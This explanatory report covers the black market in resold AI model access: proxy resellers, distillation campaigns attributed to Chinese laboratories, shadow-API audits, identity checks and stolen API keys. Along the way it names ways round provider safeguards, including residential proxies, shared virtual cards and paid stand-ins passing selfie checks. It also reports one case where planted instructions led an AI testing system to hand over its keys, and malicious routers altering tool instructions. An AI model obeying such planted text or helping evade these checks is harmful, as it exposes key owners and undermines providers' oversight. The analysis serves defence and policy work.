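| Profit or loss | −$8 | $2 |

The vendor also saves money, since 500 exchanges would have cost $50 at list price. The reseller could then sell the same logs to a second vendor for another $10 at almost no extra cost.

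With one vendor, the reseller breaks even at 1.6 cents per exchange. A provider could make it lose money again by more than doubling the cost of replacing banned accounts, or by making the logs less valuable. Anthropic says its practice of summarising Claude's reasoning reduces the logs' value.

### Laboratories as buyers and sellers

In its September report, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and it named no other laboratory as a buyer. Anthropic added that some proxy networks save users' exchanges to sell to laboratories, often without the users' knowledge.

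This supports what Qian had heard from developers, though it comes from one provider with a stake in the matter. Anthropic did not name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought or how much it paid, so it is still unclear whether log sales finance the market or are a sideline.

A laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with the provider, so account controls cannot stop the purchase. But SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

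MiniMax allegedly became a reseller itself. According to Anthropic, the shell company behind its proxy service has no obvious links to MiniMax and doesn't disclose who owns it. A laboratory that resells access can collect its customers' exchanges instead of buying logs from a vendor, and the customers' fees help cover the cost. It also gets a wider variety of prompts from people doing real work than its own staff could easily invent.

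The service's list of models includes none from China, which Anthropic takes as partial evidence that MiniMax wanted training data. But an owner interested only in resale might choose the same list, because customers go to a proxy reseller for models they can't easily get elsewhere, and people in China can use MiniMax's models directly. Such an owner would also have reason to hide its identity, since Anthropic would otherwise ban its accounts. Anthropic's report contains no evidence that the service's logs ended up in MiniMax's training data, which would be much stronger evidence.

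### Many customers on one network

Some evidence supports both Qian's description of a shared market and Anthropic's description of laboratories running their own access. MiniMax's service fits Anthropic's description, while some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which fits a shared market. These companies compete, so they more likely bought from the same suppliers than pooled their accounts.

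The dating-app studio that used Claude to pose as real people got its access from resellers too. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio mixed the personas with paid workers, roughly three to one, so that a real person could appear on a video call if someone became suspicious.

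Scientific institutions also use relays. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some biological work could have served either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says state-linked groups doing such research routinely reach Claude through relays, as well as by other means. A relay hides which institution is asking, and that is the most important evidence here because the same technical question may be harmless from one institution and worrying from another.

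A provider that recognises a shared proxy network can ban a fraudster's accounts on it without noticing the fraud. Most of the dating studio's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general enforcement against account abuse often disrupts such accounts.

### What the resellers' customers get

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the best-known test of resold access in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They use the term "shadow APIs" for services that sell indirect access to a provider's models in restricted regions, use the seller's own credentials, and do not say where the responses come from. They found 17 of these services by searching the code behind academic papers. They tested only three in depth, between September and December 2025, though Qian and others have described the study as an audit of all 17.

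The researchers tested eight models at each of the three services, counting each model at each service as one endpoint, for 24 in all. They identified the models by fingerprinting, which means sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, failed this test. In a check on endpoints the researchers had built themselves, the method was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of honest cases and missing 5% of substitutions.

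Only some of the failures suggest that a reseller substituted a cheaper model. Six endpoints matched a weaker model, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5. The other five matched a close relative of the advertised model, sometimes a larger or newer one. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, and a reseller would gain little by providing a more expensive model. Even the apparent substitutions for GPT-5 are doubtful, because those endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. The small model that their fingerprints matched probably couldn't have scored that high.

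A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, but they could not establish the cause. The near-identical drop might also mean that the resellers shared a supplier.

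Later measurements differ widely. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Relays are a broader category that can include authorised services. The researchers compared the relays' answers with official ones and found suspicious differences at seven of the ten low-price relays, but at only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. When they retested 35 pairs, the result changed for seven, so a single test is a poor basis for judging a seller. For identical requests, five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did.

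*Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market*, a study by the company BazaarLink, found far fewer problems. It covered 171 reseller endpoints over 14 days, and ten showed at least one sign of substitution. Of the 149 endpoints it could test repeatedly, only two kept showing such signs. The studies used different sellers, models and thresholds, so their results don't support a single substitution rate for the whole market.

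The studies also conflict on whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found that price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer lost, while Wu and colleagues flagged cheap relays far more often than more expensive ones. Neither result is strong, because the first comes from 24 endpoints at three services and the second compares two groups of ten relays.

Poor substitutes can harm people other than the customers who bought them. The 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Some of these papers may report results for a model that their authors never accessed. Getting redress would be difficult because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

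Customers also give up their privacy. A reseller can read everything they send, and Qian reports warnings from Chinese developers that leaked data could lead to fraud or blackmail. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, show that customers may also learn about each other's prompts. When a reseller sends two customers' requests through one account, the provider may store both in the same cache. If Alice sends a long prompt and Bob later sends the same one, Bob's bill shows that the provider had already processed it. Bob then knows that someone on the account used that text, though not who. On one commercial route, the researchers recovered part of a test prompt that they treated as unknown by guessing it piece by piece.

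The researchers tested five open-source gateways, programs that distribute requests among accounts, and all five leaked in this way when customers shared an account. The researchers saw the same leak at a lawful aggregator and on live services that other operators had built with two of the five programs. Illicit resellers probably share the weakness, since 11 of the 17 services in Zhang and colleagues' study ran on open-source software of the same general type.

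A dishonest intermediary can also change a response before the customer receives it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers that stole secrets or altered the instructions a model sent to software tools. Altered instructions are most dangerous with coding assistants, which may run them on the customer's computer.

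Some people were exposed to these risks without choosing a reseller. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, including working passwords and other login details. Anthropic found credentials from several major Chinese companies in Moonshot's traffic and credentials for a Russian government database in DeepSeek's. Moonshot sent requests through a proxy network, whose operator could also have kept copies.

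### Whether enforcement can shrink the market

Uren expects American enforcement to have little effect. He argues that many kinds of customers fund the market and that sellers earn enough to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. In his view, the logs that laboratories use for distillation are a by-product of sales that would happen anyway. He thinks the US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the government lifted at the end of June, would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models.

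Alibaba changed pools quickly, which supports him. So does the range of buyers, since students and programmers would still want Claude if every lab stopped collecting data. In the invented example above, a reseller with no log sales could break even by raising its price from $14 to $22, which would still be 78% below the list price.

The by-product argument fits SenseTime better than it fits Alibaba. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which it could not have obtained by buying a student's old conversations. It would also take more than 30 resellers like the one Kirk describes to match Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, assuming each of that reseller's roughly 900 users sent 100 a day. Large laboratories can buy some of what they want from resellers, but campaigns on Alibaba's scale have to generate their own traffic.

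That strengthens the case for acting against the largest buyers. They are few and identifiable, and they have investors and foreign business to lose, whereas an anonymous seller can reopen the next day. Uren considers action against specific companies more promising than trying to dismantle the whole market, but he has doubts about the politics, because the US government had recently held back from placing more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist for fear of escalating tensions with China.

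Buyers can also hide behind intermediaries. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company and SenseTime used data vendors, so a government would have to trace the data through these intermediaries before it could hold either company responsible. Pressure on the buyers would probably make mass collection slower and riskier but do little about the student, the dating-app studio or the research institute.

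Providers can check whether their enforcement is working by watching resellers' prices and uptime. Public lists rank the better-known transfer stations by both, according to Qian. If bans make accounts scarce, prices should rise or service should become less reliable. If a provider bans more accounts every month and neither happens, resellers are probably replacing the accounts cheaply. The provider would also need to test what the stations deliver, since a reseller short of accounts could keep its price steady by switching customers to a cheaper model.

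## Verifying who opens an account

A reseller can replace banned accounts only if new ones get through sign-up. Qian argues that each check US providers have added, from location blocking to live selfies, has led people to sell ways around it. The checks still make accounts more expensive, some by a few cents and others by perhaps a few hundred dollars. Each one also turns away some honest customers.

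### Location

A network address shows where a customer's connection reaches the internet, which may be far from the customer. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used residential proxies, services that route traffic through household internet connections. Blocking only data-centre and known VPN addresses would not have stopped them. Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China over a VPN without triggering an identity check.

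Location checks do catch some people. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, users in China often report that Anthropic suspended them without warning even though they had used a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. The checks inconvenience honest customers very little unless they travel, so a provider has no good reason to drop them.

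### Email and phone

A code sent to an email address or phone shows only that the applicant can read messages there at that moment, not who they are or whether they will still have the number next week.

Phone verification codes are cheap. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks the daily price of a code across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. Average prices ran from 8 cents for Facebook to $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), and were lower for platforms that don't show users' numbers to other people. AI accounts don't show them either, so their codes probably cost near the bottom of that range. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the Cambridge researchers who worked on the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

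Using one phone number for several accounts lowers the price per account further. *Identity Amortization* (2026) models this with prices that Thomas and colleagues had published for Google accounts. A code that verifies one account cost 14 cents, and a SIM card, which can verify several, cost 14 to 42 cents in bulk. In the data, 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more on one number. A SIM card shared by five accounts costs about 3 to 8 cents per account, and an email address adds half a cent. A provider can remove this saving by allowing only one account per number, though that would inconvenience families and small firms that share a phone.

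Providers can also refuse disposable numbers, as OpenAI does with internet phone numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied websites that let people receive texts on disposable numbers and found that few services blocked them well. Banks, governments and large companies such as Google and Facebook were sending verification codes to them. Blocking every internet number would also shut out people who use one as their regular phone number.

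### Payment card

A successful payment shows that the card works and usually which country issued it, but not that the cardholder opened the account. If the card is stolen, the provider may learn of the theft only when the cardholder disputes the charge, after the account's operator has collected the model's outputs.

Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards, card numbers that a payment company generates and links to an existing account. Many businesses use them to control spending, so a provider that refused them all would lose legitimate customers. Customers without a card that works internationally can fail a payment check even if they live in a supported country.

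*SoK* (2023), a study of how platforms can verify their users, puts the price of a fake card at $25 to $300, far more than a phone code. Operators can spread that cost by using one card for many accounts. A $25 card shared by 50 accounts costs 50 cents per account, and Anthropic found payment methods shared across DeepSeek's accounts. Limiting the number of accounts per card helps less with virtual cards, because one underlying account can produce many card numbers and the provider often can't see that they are connected.

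### Identity document

Anthropic and OpenAI both require an original, physical government photo ID and reject scans, screenshots and digital IDs. This makes it harder to submit a copied image, but the examiner still sees the document only through a camera. Qian reports that AI services can produce fake IDs realistic enough to pass verification on major platforms. *SoK* estimates that a fake ID costs $200, but that estimate dates from before such tools were common.

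A fraudster can also use a genuine document that belongs to someone else. Veriff (2026), a company that sells identity checks, reports that 31% of the documents it classified as fraudulent came from a real person's authentic ID. Of the identities it declined for possible fraud, 62% were submitted again to the same business within an hour. These figures cover only the fraud that Veriff caught, so they don't show how much it missed.

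The rate of return is a good reason to remember rejected documents and to limit how often anyone can use an accepted one. OpenAI allows each person one verification and may block people who attempt more. Anthropic's help page mentions no such limit. Neither company's rules would stop someone from using the same passport once at each provider.

Some honest applicants also fail verification. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes uploading an ID, completing the selfie and seeing a success message, then being rejected with no way to retry. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result. Anthropic allows several attempts and will review a case if they all fail. This takes more staff time, but without it a real customer can lose access because of a blurred photograph.

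### Live check

A live selfie shows that someone who resembles the photograph was in front of the camera. Qian reports that deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses of real people) have passed such remote checks. Sellers can also pass them without faking anything, and Qian describes agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to complete the verification themselves.

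Her description of the recruiters is based partly on informal conversations, and she gives no price for a verified Claude account. The closest price she gives is for iris scans from Worldcoin, a project that uses them to check that each person is distinct. Sellers collected scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

Paying real people to open accounts is an old practice. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who acquired 2,290 YouTube accounts through a website for small paid tasks for about $252, or 11 cents each. The client refused to pay for any account that YouTube had asked to verify by phone. Software that looks for many accounts with one creator would have missed these accounts, because each had a different creator.

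A recruited stand-in can pass an identity check with a genuine passport and a matching face, even though someone else will use the account. A provider could ask for another selfie a month later, which would force whoever recruited the stand-in to keep them available and pay them again. Repeating the check would also annoy honest customers.

Qian warns that sellers can reuse the stand-ins' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the stand-ins may then bear the legal consequences.

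### Company registration and ownership

To verify a business, OpenAI may ask for its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents, and may compare them with government records. It may also ask for proof that the applicant has authority to act for the company. Anthropic asks for the company's details and the representative's photo ID. These checks can establish that a company exists but may not reveal who controls it, since public registers in some countries don't name the ultimate owners.

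Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule depends on that information. Anthropic justified the rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first such public move by a major US AI company and reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. The rule also excludes Chinese-owned firms that only want help with ordinary work.

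A reviewer who applies the 50% threshold only by multiplying ownership stakes can miss a company controlled from an unsupported region. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a Singapore start-up. Multiplying the two gives the Chinese company a 36% stake, below the threshold, yet it can outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's rule also covers firms whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, so it would probably exclude the start-up.

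The shell company that MiniMax allegedly used is a harder case, because it had no obvious links to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't say whether it ran a business check on the shell company. Even a careful check might have found a properly registered company with no recorded ties to China.

### Discounted programmes

Anthropic has not published how it tightened verification for its three most exploited programmes, which serve education, security research and start-ups. Running these programmes requires a provider to judge an applicant's status or purpose, which is harder than checking identity alone. A university email address shows only that the applicant controls the mailbox, and they could be a former student or someone who bought the login. A real start-up has little history to check when it is new. A security researcher may have good reasons to send requests that would look suspicious from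 anyone else.

Start-up programmes also offer the largest reward for a successful lie because they give out the most credit. A provider could release the credits in instalments, starting with a small sum and adding more once the company has shown a working product or passed an ownership check. A fake start-up would then have to keep up the pretence for months to collect the full amount.

### What a check adds to the cost of 25,000 accounts

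In June, Anthropic reported an Alibaba campaign with about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of 1,152 exchanges per account. At the invented prices in the resale example above, 10 cents per exchange at list price and 1.4 cents from a reseller, the outputs would be worth $2.88 million at list price and about $403,000 at the reseller's price.

| Added cost per account | Total for 25,000 accounts | Share of list-price value | Share of resale value |
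|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10, roughly a phone code | $2,500 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| $3, an assumed extra check | $75,000 | 2.6% | 19% |
| $30, an assumed price for a recruited person | $750,000 | 26% | 186% |
| $200, *SoK*'s estimate for a fake ID | $5 million | 174% | 1,240% |

A check that adds $3 to the cost of each account would barely affect a laboratory that valued the outputs at list price. It would hurt a reseller more, and a $30 check could put that reseller out of business unless it got more use out of each account. A laboratory might still pay the $30, since it can't buy the outputs legally at any price.

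The figures hold only if each account needs its own identity. If ten accounts could share one $30 stand-in, the cost would fall to $3 per account. A limit of one account per person therefore matters as much as the quality of the document check.

Faster bans also raise the operator's costs. If the provider banned each account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would need 288,000 accounts, and the $3 check would cost the operator $864,000, or 30% of the list-price value. A cheap check with fast detection can cost an operator more than an expensive check on accounts that survive for weeks.

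Free credits offset the cost of passing a check. An operator who spends $3 to pass one and receives a $5 sign-up credit gains $2. Withholding the credit until a customer has made a genuine payment would remove that subsidy with little effect on honest customers.

### Whom to verify, and when

Verifying everyone at sign-up would make every account in a pool more expensive, but it would also put every honest customer through the check. If one honest applicant in fifty failed because of a poor photograph or an unaccepted document, a provider with a million honest applicants would turn away 20,000 people, nearly as many as the number of accounts in the June campaign.

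If a provider verifies only customers who spend above a certain amount, most customers avoid the check, but operators can stay below the threshold by splitting their traffic across accounts. At 10 cents an exchange, the average account in the June campaign used about $77 worth of Claude a month. A threshold of $200 a month would have missed that account while requiring many legitimate software companies to verify themselves. A spending threshold works better if it applies to the combined spending of accounts that the provider has linked to one another.

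A capability threshold is harder to get around by splitting traffic across accounts, because every account that uses the restricted model has to pass verification. OpenAI has used this approach since April 2025, when it introduced a verification process that unlocked its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). However, outputs from the unrestricted models may still be good enough for a weaker rival.

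Anthropic also requires identification when it finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. OpenAI occasionally requires identification too and, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, makes no exceptions. Checking only on suspicion inconveniences the fewest people, but it depends on the provider noticing something, and by then the operator may have collected thousands of answers. Some honest customers will also abandon the process rather than hand over a passport, so a provider shouldn't treat every abandoned check as proof of fraud.

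Google's approach is less clear from public descriptions. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares controls at four companies, describes audit logs and abuse monitoring on Google's cloud platform. The monitoring period is 90 days for most models and 60 days for designated ones, such as Claude Mythos and Fable in uses that could be either peaceful or harmful. The paper says Amazon's system identifies each customer's account and logs its activity. Investigators can use these kinds of logs to connect requests to an account, but not to confirm that the name on the account is real.

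Using all three triggers in stages is probably the most practical arrangement. New accounts would pass the low-cost checks and start with low limits. The provider would ask for a document before giving an account its strongest models or much higher limits, and again if the account's behaviour changed. Regula, another seller of identity checks, also recommends matching the check to the risk and keeping the evidence behind each decision, according to Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*. That evidence would let staff correct a mistake like the one the solo developer reported.

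### Trusted access for the riskiest capabilities

Anthropic thinks open sign-up is unsafe for some capabilities, even with good classifiers. In advanced biology, a classifier can't reliably tell whether a user intends to make a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic therefore argues that providers can safely offer frontier biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes, where they examine the user's institution as well as the account and keep enough data to spot misuse.

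These programmes suit a small number of users whose work others can vouch for. Restricted access may explain why Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, but distillers may also not have needed to target Mythos because they could reach Fable and Opus with far less effort.

Vetting institutions also has limits. Excluding everyone at institutions of adversarial states would shut out the many scientists there who do ordinary civilian work. To admit them case by case, a programme would need reviewers who understand the research.

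### What bank checks achieve against paid stand-ins

Banks have been checking customers' identities for much longer than AI companies have, under a duty known as "know your customer". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and calls this a natural extension of the checks' success in finance. It is harder to show that the checks succeed when someone is paid to open an account for another person.

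US rules require a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes. A person who opens an account in their own name and sells it to a criminal passes that test, but the bank then doesn't know who is using the account.

Fraud by real customers seems to be growing despite these checks. Biometric Update's *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* reports that first-party fraud, which people commit under their own identities, rose 20.7% in six months. The figure comes from Socure, which sells fraud prevention and whose data covers banks and other businesses. It includes much more than renting out an account, and it can't show how many people the checks deterred.

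Verification gives a bank a named person whom it can refuse in future and whom the police can question. Banks also monitor accounts after they open. For example, they must report cash transactions above $10,000, which can expose a stand-in whose deposits don't fit their income.

The same check is less useful to an AI provider. A stand-in recruited abroad for a small fee may never use the provider's products again, and so would lose nothing from a permanent ban. Local police have little reason to pursue someone who used their face to verify someone else's software account. Verification can still limit how many accounts each stand-in supports, which makes a large pool of accounts expensive. But the provider has to monitor an account after it is opened to find out who is using it.

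### Objections to identity checks

Privacy is the most common objection. When the ID checks began, some Claude users worried that Anthropic would keep their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data. Persona, the company that runs the checks, stores the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

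This keeps the documents off Anthropic's systems, but a thief could still take them from Persona's. Arlazarov's *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* describes a September 2026 case in which someone advertised more than 170 million identity documents on a crime forum. Press reports linked the documents to the verification company IDScan.net, which has confirmed only that an intruder may have accessed or copied certain customer information. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an attacker apparently paid support workers to collect customer data, including passport images, from systems they were allowed to use.

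Arlazarov, whose company works in identity verification, concludes that businesses should redesign their systems to hold as little identity data as possible. But a provider that deletes everything can't recognise a rejected passport when someone resubmits it an hour later, and can't easily review an appeal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the images after a short appeal period and keep only a scrambled code made from the document number with a secret key. The code would reveal a repeat attempt without giving a thief a usable passport.

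Document checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no valid photo ID, and others have only a digital or temporary one, which both companies reject. In another post on OpenAI's forum, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they live. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, but its list includes residence permits, which might help a Russian who has settled in one of them. Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the checks threatened Chinese start-ups and technology companies that had been getting around Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic intended that effect, so this objection is weaker than the one about migrants.

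OpenAI reduces the effect of failing verification by letting people keep their existing access. Anthropic can't do the same for accounts it already suspects of fraud without letting the suspected fraud continue. It could accept other proof of identity, such as a letter from a university or employer, but staff would have to check each letter, and people would try to forge those too.

The last objection concerns people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a security researcher studying criminals or a journalist protecting a source. The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, argues in *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* that mandatory checks on cyber-related work would catch much routine activity, because nobody can clearly separate it from the risky part. Some companies would then avoid security work altogether, leaving fewer people to find weaknesses.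 The institute wants to try tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity first.

Penalties and police budgets would do little against operators in countries that don't cooperate with American investigators. The argument about routine work is stronger. Staged verification answers part of it, since people could use ordinary models under low limits without showing a passport, but would have to identify themselves to use the strongest cyber capabilities. The Cato Institute accepts that checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas, so it and the providers mostly disagree about how advanced a model should be before checks apply.

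## Stolen keys, cloud platforms and other indirect access

Sign-up checks cover only the person who opens an account. They don't help when the account is genuine but someone else is using it, such as a thief with a customer's key or a stranger whose requests arrive through two other companies.

### What an API key authorises

A customer's software sends its API key with every request. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider typically handles the key. The provider's server checks that the key is valid, finds the account it belongs to, and looks up that account's permissions and remaining allowance. It then runs the model, returns the answer and records the usage against the account.

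None of these steps identifies a person. Customers' software has to be able to call the model with nobody at the keyboard, so the provider can't check a person's identity each time. Anyone who copies the key can therefore send requests as the customer until someone cancels it. Thieves can use a stolen session token in much the same way. A website issues this token after a user logs in, so a thief who has one can skip the login.

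A thief can sell a key or use it to run their own work at the owner's expense. Anthropic adds that the key gives the thief cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. If the owner is an established business that pays its bills, the thief also benefits from that record.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that thieves were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys were for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and the thieves had collected them from public websites.

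Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes the group responsible, which the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made sexual images, including images of celebrities made without their consent. The keys alone may not have been enough, since Microsoft's complaint alleges that the group also used technical measures to get around the company's protections, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

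Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Cancelling the stolen keys would have been quicker than suing, but the group could have kept collecting new ones.

The size of the operation is uncertain. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers to say that the group's proxy had more than 3,500 users and might be stealing millions from Azure. Microsoft published a screenshot of the email but gave no estimate of its own. It says some of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

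### How keys get out

Reliable figures on key theft are scarce. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that security companies' counts of leaked keys depend on what each company scans for, how it handles duplicates and whether it checks that a key still works. The paper also cites earlier research that found large numbers of keys and other secrets in public GitHub code, many still working long after their owners posted them.

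AI agents, which act through software tools on a user's behalf, can leak keys too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format. Some of the strings could have been expired keys or invented examples.

Thieves search on a much larger scale. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that developers had left in the code. Searching on this scale now takes little effort, but the number of apps doesn't indicate how many AI keys the affiliate found.

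The same group of criminals also stole AI keys during break-ins. They used one victim's key for about three weeks while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment-card details. A key owner who looked only at monthly bills could easily have missed the misuse until it was over.

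In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, relying entirely on stolen keys. He had found the keys in publicly accessible containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. He rotated among the keys, so his requests blended in with those of their owners. By the end he had gained access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations he was tracking.

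In a third case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would process, and the system gave him its working keys for several providers. He then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. It also says the thieves in these cases took keys from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

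*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes one defence against this kind of theft. The company keeps the key in a separate vault. When the model generates a request to a service, other software adds the key and sends the request. An attacker can't get the key from the model because the model never receives it, but might still trick the model into misusing the service.

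### Limiting the damage

Companies can start by giving each key as few permissions as possible. A key that works only for one model, and only from the company's own servers, is of little use to someone who finds it in public code. These restrictions don't protect against an intruder who is already on those servers. An app on customers' phones shouldn't contain a key. It should send requests to the company's server, which can hold the key and limit each user.

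A spending cap limits the bill even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a company normally spends $100 a day on a model and caps its key at $150 a day. A thief could take up to $50 a day without interrupting the company's own use, or $1,050 over three weeks. A thief who spent $2,000 a day on an uncapped key would run up $42,000 in the same time. However, a thief who uses up the day's allowance also shuts down the company's service. An alert well before the limit would give staff time to replace the key.

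A key that expires after a day could have cut a three-week theft to one day, provided the thief couldn't get the next one. Anthropic found criminals who offered cheap access to AI models and infected their customers' computers with software that stole keys and session tokens. When a victim replaced a stolen credential, the software sent the criminals the new one. Other intruders created extra keys inside their victims' accounts. A company that changes its key without finding out how the first one was stolen may soon have the new one stolen too.

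Providers and code-hosting sites can also scan public code for leaked keys. This works best when each provider's keys have a distinctive format, although that format also helps thieves search for them. Scanning cannot find a key in a private system or in a message between criminals. When a scanner finds a working key in public, the provider can cancel it immediately, which may break the customer's product, or contact the customer and wait for a reply. Cancelling immediately is usually better, since anyone who finds the key can already use it.

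When a key is stolen, the account holder normally pays for the thief's usage. OpenAI and Anthropic hold customers responsible for activity under their accounts, though a provider may choose to waive a bill. If a payment card is stolen, the cardholder can dispute the charge and the provider may lose the money. Providers therefore have a weaker financial reason to stop key theft than card fraud.

Making providers refund every disputed bill would strengthen that reason, but it would also encourage resellers to use a key heavily and then report it stolen. A default spending cap, set at a small multiple of each customer's usual bill, would avoid much of the problem. Customers expecting a busy month could raise the cap after confirming the change.

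### What the provider loses at each hand-over

A request may pass through several companies before it reaches the model:

**End user → product → aggregator → cloud platform → provider**

The prompt usually passes through every company to the model, since the model can't answer without it. Often only the first company knows who the user is, and each company pays the next from its own account. The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, though contracts vary and few requests go through every stage.

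| Route | Who knows the end user | Who can read the prompt | Whom the end user pays | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Provider | Provider | Provider | Nothing, if the account is genuine |
| Stolen key | No company | Provider | Nobody, or a reseller | The real user's identity, hidden behind the key owner's |
| Cloud platform | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the provider if their agreement allows it | Cloud company | Sign-up and payment details, unless the cloud company shares them |
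| Aggregator | Aggregator | Aggregator and the company hosting the model | Aggregator | Network address, payment details and often any separation between users |
| Product built on a model | Company behind the product | That company and the provider | That company, if anyone | The end user's identity and sometimes their purpose |
| Shared subscription | Whoever shares the login | Provider | Whoever shares the login | The number of people using the account and their names |

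An aggregator can hide its users without meaning to. It sends requests from its own servers with its own key, so the provider sees one large customer. A laboratory's requests may be only a small part of that customer's traffic, and banning the account would also cut off the aggregator's other users. The provider needs the aggregator's help to single out the laboratory.

US agencies accuse Chinese developers of exploiting these gaps. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the developers' central software chose among providers and routes, partly by price. They reportedly used aggregators that obscure user information, and also had their own systems that automatically removed identifying metadata. Asking aggregators to pass on more information would therefore help only where the information they received was accurate.

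Protections may also differ between access routes. Tom's Hardware reports that after the July 2026 campaign to extract hidden reasoning, OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that had used their services. OpenAI still had to ensure that partner-hosted models had the same protections as its own tools. Until protections match, an operator blocked on one route may find the same model easier to exploit on another.

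A public chatbot can also provide indirect access. Hou and colleagues cite a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into a back end for coding tools. A check on Chipotle's account would have found a real restaurant company. Chipotle could reduce such misuse by limiting how much each visitor can ask and making the chatbot reject questions unrelated to its restaurants.

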